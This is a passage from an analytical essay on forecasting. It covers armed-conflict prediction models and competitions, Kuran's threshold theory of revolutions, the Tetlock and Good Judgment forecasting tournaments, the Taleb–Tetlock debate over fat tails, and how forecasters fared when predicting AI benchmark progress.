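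That onset model scores poorly overall because most of the conflict in the data is already under way, but it is the best of the 16 at identifying the first month of a conflict. Including it in a simple average of all the models would have worsened the forecasts for ongoing wars, so the researchers weight each model by its past performance. A team that chose models by overall score alone could easily have discarded the onset model.

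The combined system scored an AUPRC of 0.864 on conflict in African countries in 2016–18, up from 0.838 for the old version. Baillie and colleagues' model of onsets scored about a tenth of that. The scores are not directly comparable, because to compare the two versions of VIEWS the researchers counted a country as in conflict in any month with at least one battle death, rather than the 25 that VIEWS now requires. Such months are far more common than the onset of a crisis, so guessing would score well above 0.02. Still, the gap shows how much a headline score depends on whether a forecaster gets credit for wars that have already started.

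Hegre, Bell and colleagues also graded the forecasts that VIEWS published between July 2018 and December 2019. They were about as accurate as earlier tests had suggested, so this system did not fail immediately on new data. Eighteen months is a short test, though, and the longer forecasts had some problems. In early 2020, VIEWS gave Burkina Faso a high but falling probability of conflict over the next three years. Violence then grew much worse, and the country had two coups in 2022.

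The results for onsets alone come mainly from Mueller and Rauh, whose newspaper data raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.79 for countries with ten years of calm. When they forecast a year ahead instead of a month, their model scored 0.96 across all cases and 0.73 on the hard ones. They also added inputs like those of the 2010 instability model, including type of government, child mortality and conflict in neighbouring countries. These had some predictive power, but much less than conflict history, and did not consistently improve a model that already used conflict history and news.

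### The prediction competitions

In the VIEWS team's first competition, outside researchers had to predict changes in the number of deaths. PRIO's summary, *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, says that a decade of research had greatly improved forecasts of whether a conflict, or a peace, would continue, but that even sophisticated models still missed sudden changes. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that most entries in the first competition did worse than the no-change forecast on common measures.

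That paper sets out the rules of a second competition, for which 13 teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts. Teams had to give a probability distribution over the number of deaths in each month instead of a single number. The change matters most for peaceful countries. One forecast might give a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, while another gives a 40% chance of none and a 60% chance of two. Both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first shows a risk of war.

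The organisers also scored very simple rules on past data to show teams what they had to beat. For each year, the rules could use data only up to the previous October. The table gives their average error per country per month on the main score, which measures the distance between the forecast distribution and the actual number of deaths. The error of a forecast of zero is the number of people killed, so the first column also shows how violent each year was.

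| Year | Always forecast zero | Repeat October's deaths | Treat the past 12 months as equally likely outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 |
| All six years | 56.8 | 158.2 | 49.4 |

In the calmer years from 2018 to 2020, a country's recent past was a good guide to how many deaths to forecast. In 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, forecasting zero deaths everywhere beat both rules based on history. Past data gave little sign of the war in Ukraine, and the rules predicted too much violence in places like Afghanistan, where the fighting had died down. Nine of the ten largest monthly errors of the zero forecast came from Ethiopia and Ukraine, so a few months in two countries largely determine which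 forecast scores best on this measure.

The very large error in 2023 probably came from Ethiopia. October 2022 was among the deadliest months of the war in its Tigray region, and the two sides signed a peace agreement in early November. A rule that repeated October's deaths predicted the same toll for every month of 2023. The end of a war can be as sharp a break as its beginning, and a forecaster who assumes recent death rates will continue will miss both.

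Later research still has this problem. The model in *The geometry of conflict* predicts future deaths only in zones that had some in the previous 12 months. This covers most deaths, because active conflicts tend to stay where they are, but misses those in newly violent zones. The paper suggests two-stage models, scored separately on their errors in active zones and on whether they predict onsets of violence elsewhere, with a high reward for each onset predicted.

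### Assad's fall and later uprisings

The second competition asked for real forecasts of July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. On 8 December 2024, rebels took Damascus and ended more than fifty years of rule by the Assad family, less than two weeks after launching their offensive. The competition's scores for Syria don't show whether any team expected this, because the teams were forecasting deaths in armed conflict. Syria had been at war since 2011, so the teams were forecasting a continuing conflict, and they could predict the number of deaths well without considering whether the government would survive.

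Models of the task force's type did not cover Assad's fall either. Both the 2010 model and Baillie and colleagues' successor leave out countries that are already in crisis, and Syria's crisis had started 13 years earlier. The two main kinds of system forecast how deadly a war will be and whether a calm country will enter a crisis, so neither was built to forecast the fall of a government already at war.

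These models can also miss mass protests, which brought down governments in Bangladesh in August 2024 and Nepal in September 2025, with hundreds of deaths in Bangladesh. The competition's target was deaths in fighting between a government and another organised armed force, so police shootings of unarmed protesters would hardly affect it. A change of government that led to freer elections would not count as an adverse regime change under the task force's definition. To estimate the probability that a particular ruler will be gone within a year, a forecaster needs a model built for that event and a record of how often such forecasts have been right.

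## Are revolutions unpredictable in principle, or only hard to predict?

The instability models may have failed only because their data were poor, and a model with better data might one day predict the month in which a ruler will fall. The economist Timur Kuran doubts this. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he argues that revolutions surprise people because the crucial facts stay hidden, even from the people who carry the revolutions out.

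People living under a harsh government have good reason to hide their dislike of it while it looks strong. Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means expressing a preference in public that differs from your private one. When most people do it, a hated government appears popular, and its opponents can't tell how many others feel as they do. A small event can then lead a few of them to oppose it openly, others follow, and support for the government may collapse within days.

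Kuran defines a revolution as a rapid, fundamental change in the social order caused by a massive shift in the political views people express. A coup that only replaces the leaders doesn't count. His argument therefore covers only some of the crises on the task force's list, which included many coups and civil wars.

### An example with ten people

In Kuran's theory, each person joins a protest once a large enough share of the group has joined, and that share is her threshold. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The person with a threshold of 0 protests whatever the others do, and she makes up 10% of the group. Everyone else needs to see at least 20%, so the protest stops at one person.

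Now suppose the police beat the second person's brother, and her threshold falls from 20% to 10%. She joins, which brings the share to 20%. That is enough for the third person to join, which brings it to 30%, and so on until nine people are protesting. Only the person who needs to see 100% stays at home.

The table adds a second society, B, which differs from the first in one threshold.

| Society | Thresholds (%) | Protesters at first | Protesters after the second person's threshold falls to 10 |
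|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 | 2 |

In both societies, an observer first sees a lone protester. That protest leads to a revolution in A and a tiny demonstration in B, because the third person's threshold is 20 in A and 30 in B. No one else knows that threshold, including the government and the second person when she decides to go out. The third person may not know it herself, since she has never faced the choice.

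The details of the rule matter too. *COU 4*, a university exercise based on Kuran's model, has each person count herself in the share of people protesting. Under that rule, the second person in society A would be indifferent between protesting and staying at home, so the outcome would depend on how she broke the tie.

The level of anger is also a poor guide to whether people will protest. Ornstein's *Tipping Points*, a course on prediction, describes a classroom in which every student would stand up and protest if just one other student did. The students are all furious, but none of them protests until one gets slightly angrier and stands up first.

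### Why people switch sides

Kuran's 1989 paper derives the thresholds from a trade-off between safety and honesty. Let x be a person's private position on a scale from 0 (the government's programme) to 1 (the opposition's), and let S be the share of people she expects to support the opposition openly. Her two options are worth

backing the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

backing the opposition: F(S) + N(x).

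f and F are the rewards of being known as a supporter of one side, such as a job, protection or the company of friends, and they grow with the size of that side. N is her satisfaction from being honest, which grows as her public position gets closer to her private one. She changes sides when the second sum exceeds the first. As S rises, the government's rewards shrink and the opposition's grow, so people with milder and milder objections switch. Neither sum includes the benefit of living under a better government, because one person's choice hardly affects who governs.

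In Kuran's model, private discontent can't start a revolution by itself. Even people who loathe the government may not openly oppose it while no one else does. Kuran cites Snyder and Tilly's finding that collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 was uncorrelated with mass discontent.

A government can start a revolution by becoming milder, since that makes speaking out less dangerous. Kuran thinks this happened in France before 1789 and in Iran in the late 1970s, when the Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts, partly to forestall American pressure over human rights. The same effect may help explain why partial autocracies had about six times the odds of instability that full autocracies had in the 2010 instability model.

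### The record of surprise

Kuran cites well-informed people with a lot to lose who did not see revolutions coming. In September 1977, the CIA studied Iran and judged the Shah's position very secure. He fled sixteen months later. The Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, his aides were still looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa ran out in April. In Switzerland in early 1917, Lenin predicted that his generation would die before the revolution came to Russia. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell, the British ambassador reported some disorders but "nothing serious".

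*Now out of Never* (1991) extends the argument to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe and predicts that revolutions will go on surprising the world. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which the instability model missed, fit that prediction.

These cases can't show how often revolutions come as a surprise, because Kuran chose them for being surprising. He compares his approach to medical research on why seemingly healthy people die suddenly of heart attacks, and leaves out changes of government that follow long civil wars. Even among his cases, the Russian revolution was only a partial surprise. The country had been through a revolution in 1905, and neither friends nor enemies of the Tsar thought his power fully secure.

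Kuran also explains why such events look predictable afterwards. Historians notice the facts that fit the outcome. Some trace Iran's revolution to disappointment over falling oil revenues after 1975, although Turkey, Brazil and India also suffered badly from that decade's economic shocks and had no revolution. People also rewrite their own pasts, since those who served the old government have a reason to claim they always opposed it. A forecaster who learns the warning signs from histories written afterwards will therefore learn some that nobody could have seen at the time and others that were just as visible in countries that had no revolution.

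### Can anyone measure what people hide?

Anyone who knew all ten thresholds could predict exactly what would happen in societies A and B. So in the simple model, revolutions are unpredictable only because information is missing, and researchers can try to collect it.

Kuran defines a society's revolutionary potential, which in his examples equals the share of people who would end up backing the opposition minus the share people must expect to back it before a revolution starts. If the opposition would end up with 80% support but people must first expect 50%, the potential is 0.3. If it would end up with everyone's support and people must first expect only 20%, the potential is 0.8. Both societies look equally calm beforehand. Kuran thought researchers might soon be able to track this number, which would help them identify the countries most likely to have a revolution.

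By the same arithmetic, society A scores 0.7 (0.9 − 0.2) and society B scores 0.6 (0.9 − 0.3). Even if these measurements were perfect, a forecaster would rightly list both societies as dangerous but still not know which would have the revolution.

Some of the hidden information has always existed on paper. *Now out of Never* cites an official opinion-research bulletin from communist Czechoslovakia, with a reminder to pollsters not to show it even to their friends. A government that polls its citizens in secret may know better than they do how unpopular it is.

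Outside researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hold a dangerous opinion without learning which people hold it. They split a sample randomly in half. People in one half read four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in the other half do the same with those four plus one that is dangerous to endorse, such as "the president should go". If the first half agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, then about 60% of people want the president to go.

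The method is better at measuring dislike than at forecasting. With 1,000 people in each half, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error is roughly nine percentage points either way. The list also measures private opinion, not how large a crowd each person would need to see before joining in. That threshold may differ greatly between two people who dislike the president equally, for example because one of them has children to feed.

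Protests reveal thresholds more directly. In Barbera's (2019) model, demonstrations show how many people are willing to act better than social media does, because taking part takes more effort and risk. Governments can also learn from the size of protests and counter-protests. Some of the missing information is therefore available before a government falls, though forecasters can still misread it. For example, the demonstrations that led to Iran's revolution had already begun when the CIA judged the Shah secure.

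### Two arguments that go further

Better surveys would not make revolutions predictable if the thresholds keep changing. Kurzman (2011), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation*, draws on evidence from the Iranian Revolution to argue that people in a revolution are mostly confused and act on their best guesses about what others will do. Those guesses can change quickly, in ways that neither participants nor observers can predict. If Kurzman is right, even an accurate poll could be useless within days, because the information a forecaster needs would not have existed when the poll was taken.

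The other argument is that a forecast can change the outcome. Kuran points out that announcing a high revolutionary potential may set off a revolution, or may lead the government to take decisive action and prevent one. This limits public forecasts more than private ones, since a forecast kept secret doesn't affect events. It also complicates grading, because a correct warning that leads a government to prevent a revolt will count as a false alarm.

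The nearest thing to an experiment on replaying history concerns pop music. In 2006 Salganik, Dodds and Watts had thousands of people choose among songs by unknown bands. They divided some of them into eight separate groups in which each person could see how often earlier members had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups, though the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. So when people copy one another, the same starting point can lead to different winners, but knowing the quality of the options still helps a forecaster. It is uncertain how well this result carries over to revolutions, where taking part can lead to prison.

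### How a little randomness helps

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) challenges the idea that tiny differences decide the outcome. It starts from two crowds of 100 people imagined by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. In one, the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each, and everyone joins the riot. In the other, the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, and the riot stops at one person.

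That result assumes that people follow their thresholds perfectly. Macy and Evtushenko let people be a little erratic instead, so that each person takes part with probability

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is her threshold, L is the percentage of the crowd already taking part, and m sets how strictly people stick to their thresholds. At m = 0.2, one of the values they use, someone whose threshold is exactly met joins half the time. Someone whose threshold is ten points too high joins 12% of the time.

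In Granovetter's second crowd, this closes the gap almost at once. With one person rioting, each of the two people with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of joining in the next round, so there is about a 70% chance that at least one does. Macy and Evtushenko found that randomness removed most of the unpredictability in their simulations, and that its effects were stronger in larger groups. Countries are very large groups, so Kuran's ten-person example probably exaggerates how much depends on any one person.

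They don't claim that this makes collective behaviour predictable. Randomness can also start a cascade in a crowd where nobody is willing to go first, and they suggest this may explain surprises like the Arab Spring. A forecaster who knew how much such a crowd wanted change might expect a revolt eventually, but would not know the day, because the start depends on chance.

### When, where and how often

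In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an essay on China, Nathan (2013) describes political regime transitions as "inevitable but not predictable". Whether that is true depends on what a forecaster is trying to predict, such as when or where a revolution will happen, or how many there will be.

The date of a revolution is the hardest part to predict. Andrei Amalrik, a Soviet dissident, published *Will the Soviet Union Survive until 1984?* in 1969. He was right to doubt the country's future, but it lasted until 1991. Nathan reported in January 2013 that more observers than at any time since 1989 thought the resilience of China's government was nearing its limits, though he thought fundamental change unlikely. The Communist Party had already survived a deadly earthquake, a tainted-milk scandal and the fall of a leading politician, Bo Xilai, and almost fourteen years later it is still in power.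 Nathan notes that theory can't explain why one event triggers a revolution when similar ones don't.

The claim that timing is unknowable is too strong if it covers every kind of upheaval and every horizon. Mueller and Rauh's newspaper data helped predict armed conflict in long-peaceful countries a month ahead, although the accuracy measure, AUROC, also reflects how well forecasts identify riskier countries, not only when conflict will start. Forecasts should also improve once crowds are on the streets or a neighbouring government falls. In Barbera's model, a revolution in one region gives people elsewhere information that can trigger or discourage their own. After Ben Ali fled Tunisia, a forecaster had good reason to raise the probability of a revolution in Egypt.

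*Preference Falsification* (Sunstein, 2025) includes the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump among the events that hidden preferences can make hard to anticipate. But elections have known dates, and a secret ballot removes most of the reason to lie, so they are much easier to forecast than a revolution under a dictatorship.

Where revolutions will happen is partly predictable. The 2010 model ranked countries well in one decade and hardly better than chance in the next, so even a very useful ranking can lose its value. Kuran's theory allows for such rankings because some of the conditions that make cascades likely are observable. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019), which tests the theory in a computer simulation, reports that cascades are rare and that their likelihood depends on how much people know about the wider system.

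Rankings seem to work less well for unarmed revolutions than for civil wars. Ustyuzhanin (2024) notes in *Wealth and Rebellion* that researchers agree that the risk of civil war falls as average income rises, but do not agree on how income affects unarmed revolutions, which are now more common than armed ones. He suggests this is partly because earlier studies assumed that income has a linear effect. Chenoweth and Ulfelder's 2017 study of nonviolent uprisings compared explanations based on grievances, modernisation, resources for organising and political opportunity. Political opportunity, roughly how much room a system leaves for opposition, predicted best on data held back from the models. But Bowlsby and colleagues found that the accuracy of this approach also varied over time.

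The number of crises is the easiest of the three to forecast, because it doesn't require knowing anyone's threshold. The task force's crises are not all revolutions, but they give a rough idea. The worldwide test of the 2010 model covered 21 onsets in 1995–2004, and the retest covered 17 in 2005–2014. In that second decade, when the ranking of countries failed, a forecaster who predicted the same number of onsets as before would have been off by four, well within the range of chance.

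Single years are harder to predict. If crises averaged two a year and occurred independently, a year with five or more would happen about once every nineteen years. Such years are more common than that because revolutions can spread to neighbouring countries, as in 1989 and 2011.

The rate of revolutions also changes over longer periods. Grinin and Grinin (2023), in *Revolutionary Process of the 20th Century*, link a rise in the number of revolutions to faster modernisation, and find that revolutionary activity moved away from the richest and most powerful countries. A forecaster who took her base rate from the nineteenth century would have expected too few revolutions in the twentieth, and too large a share of them in those countries.

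## What have forecasting tournaments shown that people can predict?

A statistical model of instability uses only the inputs its builders gave it, while a person can draw on anything she knows, including a rumour that the president has fallen out with his generals. Forecasting tournaments test how much this extra knowledge helps by asking many people for probabilities of the same future events and scoring their forecasts once the outcomes are known.

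### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years running the first large study of this kind in world politics, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), which he co-wrote, puts the total at about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. (Some accounts give 82,361, probably because they count the probability of each outcome separately.) According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of the book, each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. For example, the outcomes might be a government losing, holding or gaining ground at the next election, or economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between.

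In his review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports that the experts were beaten by simple algorithms that extend the recent past into the future, and by a wide margin by statistical models that predict a quantity from its own earlier values and those of related variables. Tetlock and colleagues recall that experts had trouble beating base rates when predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, and that specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields.

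Most of the questions resolved within one, three or five years. Specialists and outsiders both became less accurate as the horizon lengthened, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the kind of event. The book's main results don't cover longer horizons, although some readers took them as proof that long-range forecasting is futile.

Tetlock's best-known finding, that experts hardly beat a chimpanzee throwing darts, depends partly on the choice of questions. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *Tackling Tetlock* that the sample was skewed toward hard questions. An expert on Europe knows that Belgium will not invade France next year, but a study that leaves out such questions doesn't measure that knowledge.

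Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who piece together many smaller, sometimes conflicting ideas. The foxes were better calibrated and better at telling what would happen from what would not.

### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, held a larger contest from 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes how five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, most about events between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013.

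IARPA judged the teams by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the project's average Brier scores on more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, the rival teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

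Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute gains in accuracy to five things: finding talented people, training them in probability, putting them in teams, grouping the best of them in elite teams, and using new algorithms to combine the forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues report that selecting superforecasters, the people with the best records, improved accuracy by 25–40%, and that training improved it by 8–12%. The training taught people to look for reference classes, to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels, and to extrapolate trends. These are mostly methods for routine questions. Forecasters were already only about 3% overconfident, and training and teamwork together cut that to 1%.

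The algorithms did more than average the forecasts. One of the project's papers gives reasons for pushing the average closer to 0 or 100%. If several people each arrive at 70% from different evidence, their combined evidence usually justifies a higher figure.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also roughly estimate that, to catch half of the events that happen, superforecasters would raise false alarms on 16% of those that don't, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Those figures imply an AUROC of about 0.76 for superforecasters and 0.64 for ordinary forecasters. That is a large gap between people, but the project's headline comparisons were all with other people, not with a rule such as "nothing will change".

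### What the questions left out

IARPA wanted questions that were neither hopeless nor trivial, so it used only questions about events that its experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of happening. This is a sensible way to find the best forecasters, but it removes most regime-break questions. A country that has been calm for ten years has only about a 2.4% risk of conflict each year, well below the 10% cut-off, so the project's success is little evidence that people can solve the hard problem of conflict prediction.

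The questions also needed an answer that anyone could check by a fixed date. "Will a clash kill at least one person this year?" has one, but "Is the army losing faith in the president?" doesn't, even though an official may care more about the army. Tournaments also covered only the questions that someone thought to ask. If nobody had asked in 2010 whether Ben Ali would fall, a tournament that year could have ended with excellent scores without revealing that its forecasters had missed the Arab Spring.

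Tournaments did include some questions about upheaval. One was whether Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would collapse in 2013. He was still in power at the end of that year, so forecasters who gave the collapse a low probability scored well. Their scores don't distinguish those who understood why he would survive from those who always predicted survival.

### How to score well by expecting calm

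Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each year and happens once over fifty years. The table gives five forecasters' average scores and their logarithmic scores. The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every year | 0.2500 | 0.693 |
| 0% every year | 0.0200 | Infinite |
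| 0.1% every year | 0.0200 | 0.139 |
| 2% every year | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| 20% in five years, including the right one, and 0% in the rest | 0.0160 | 0.050 |

If an event happens in one year out of 50, a forecaster who says 2% every year gets a Brier score of (49 × 0.02² + 0.98²)/50, or 0.0196. She is perfectly calibrated, and if nobody can tell the years apart, 2% is the best anyone can do. Her score is far better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%, but she has given no warning of the year in which the event happens.

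A forecaster who thinks the event impossible scores almost as well as one who correctly gives it a 2% chance each year. A forecaster who could narrow the event's timing from fifty years to five would be very valuable to a government, yet his score would improve by less than 0.004. That difference would be too small to notice in a tournament that averages hundreds of questions. Most four-year tournaments would not reveal it, because there is a 92% chance (0.98⁴) that no such event occurs in that time.

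The log score separates these people much better, because it heavily penalizes anyone who gives a tiny probability to something that happens. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it when the aim is to stop forecasters from missing catastrophes. But it can't help before the event, because in a calm year the forecaster who says 0% still gets a better log score than the one who says 2%.

In their long-range study, specialists on nuclear proliferation gave an average 5% chance in 1997 that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody used one, and across the ten-year and 25-year questions the specialists had the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first decade, the specialists would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. Neither outcome would show whose probability was closer to the true risk.

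### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader and the author of *The Black Swan*, argues that even a perfect record on yes-or-no questions leaves out most of what matters. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) separate "binaries", which either happen or don't, from exposures whose size can vary, such as a company's losses or the deaths in a war. They argue that most real exposures are of the second kind, and that people often mistake a forecast of the event for a forecast of the damage. A passage reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* gives the First World War as an example. A few observers saw that the great powers might fight, but virtually nobody foresaw that the war would kill twenty million people.

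The mathematics depends on how quickly extreme outcomes become rarer. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, contrasts thin tails with fat tails. Height has a thin tail, so people over two metres tall are on average only slightly over two metres. War deaths have a fat tail, so wars that kill more than a million people kill several million on average. If the chance of exceeding a size x falls in proportion to x^(−α), the average size of the events above a high threshold K is

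K × α/(α − 1), for α greater than 1.

Suppose two analysts agree that there is a 2% chance next year of a war that kills more than a million people. One thinks the tail exponent α is 1.5 and expects such a war to kill three million, while the other thinks it is 1.1 and expects eleven million. Multiplying by the 2% chance gives 60,000 expected deaths for the first analyst and 220,000 for the second. Because both forecast 2%, they will get the same Brier score whether or not the war happens.

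Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, take the argument further, using the COVID-19 pandemic. They estimate that α for pandemic deaths is below 1, where the formula gives no finite average. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so a true average exists, but it depends almost entirely on disasters too rare to appear in the record. Even at α = 1.13, an average needs about 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as one from 30 observations of a normally distributed quantity. They call superforecasting a "masquerade" and conclude that nobody should forecast a single number for such quantities, and that policy should prepare for the extremes, as the Dutch do when they build dykes.

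Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that their programme was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that resolve quickly, and never tried to estimate extreme risks. They compare the criticism to dismissing doctors who improve people's eyesight by 30% because the patients still can't see predators miles away. They argue that their work complements Taleb's, because better forecasters give fewer false alarms for each disaster they correctly predict, while Taleb is concerned with how many false alarms a society should tolerate.

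Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also argue that precaution needs probabilities. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, and limit their argument to fat-tailed processes that multiply and threaten a whole system, such as contagion. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers answer that someone still has to judge which stories are too improbable to act on, such as a fear that the Large Hadron Collider will destroy the world.

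In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) reject this proposed reconciliation. They interpret the 2013 paper to mean that the two approaches are not complementary for fat-tailed quantities, and say this is why Taleb refused to join the IARPA exercise. They add that the probability of crossing a threshold and the expected damage beyond it can move in opposite directions. If a distribution becomes more skewed, fewer events may cross the threshold while those that do become much larger. They also ask whether raising the estimate of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers had used a larger change as their example, asking what a president would have done in 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%.

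Taleb and colleagues are right that the probability of an event does not determine its damage, but they go too far in claiming that skill at predicting one provides no information about the other. In the example of the two analysts, if the chance of a large war doubles and α stays the same, expected deaths also double. A planner needs both a good probability estimate and the shape of the tail.

They also leave the objection about frivolous risks largely unanswered. The shape of a tail can guide policy on wars and pandemics because both have long records, but a new technology has no record to estimate it from. Forecasters' probabilities may also be poor for new technologies, and neither side has shown that its method works for them.

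The two sides could settle part of the dispute by experiment. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concede that the benefits of selection and training probably shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody had tested where this happens. They also accept that forecasts of extreme risks should cover a range of outcomes and be scored by a rule such as the log score. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists answered questions about human catastrophe, was an early attempt to study such risks.

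### Forecasts over 25 years

Few long-range forecasts are suitable for grading. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review of past exercises by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that many forecasts were too vague to judge, that the data needed to check them were often missing, and that few came with a stated level of confidence. One forecast from 1980 predicted that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, but because the forecast gave no probability, it can't be used to assess the forecaster's calibration.

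The small study by Tetlock and colleagues is unusually valuable. In it, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 forecast nuclear proliferation over five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about changes to borders, including secessions. Nine of the 40 changes happened within 25 years. The study used questions on which change was slow and fairly rare, to give forecasters a fair chance.

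The table compares their Brier scores with those of a no-change forecast and a base-rate forecast. The base-rate forecast had an unfair advantage because it used the actual frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Topic and horizon | No change | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
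| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists only matched the simple rules at five years, when almost nothing had changed, but clearly beat them at ten and 25 years. Over 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists also raised proportionally fewer false alarms. When they gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists.

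Specialists and non-specialists both beat the base rate when forecasting border changes, but the specialists did no better than the non-specialists. Over 25 years, specialists gave a 37% chance of change to the borders that changed and 14% to those that did not, while non-specialists gave 41% and 14%.

The most likely explanation is that a bomb takes years of visible preparation. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. A declaration breaks with the country's past, but anyone who followed weapons programmes could already see its causes. Border changes depend more on wars and political crises, and Tetlock and colleagues suggest that political science offers fewer durable principles about these than nuclear engineering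 does about bombs.

The evidence for the specialists' skill is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. All ten "yes" outcomes on nuclear weapons, counted across the two rounds and three horizons, involved India, Pakistan and North Korea. If those three governments had held back, the specialists' high probabilities would have counted as false alarms. Forecasters could also answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all the answers were zero, so the study can't show whether anyone could tell a 1% risk from a 4% one.

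## How well have forecasts of AI progress done, and on which questions?

Forecasts about AI often resolve sooner than forecasts about borders or nuclear weapons, so quite a few can already be graded. The largest early batch comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran it from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another.

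By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters beat neither the no-change forecast nor trend extrapolation. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have slightly beaten the no-change forecast, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

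The simple rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions were routine ones, about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that kept changing slowly. The AI questions were different. The table gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
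| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A no-change forecast would have been wrong on all four questions. The four misses are closer to one mistake than to four, because the same improvement in language models led to every result. Still, the superforecasters' errors were much larger than the specialists'.

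The participants were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024, their medians were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes respectively, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

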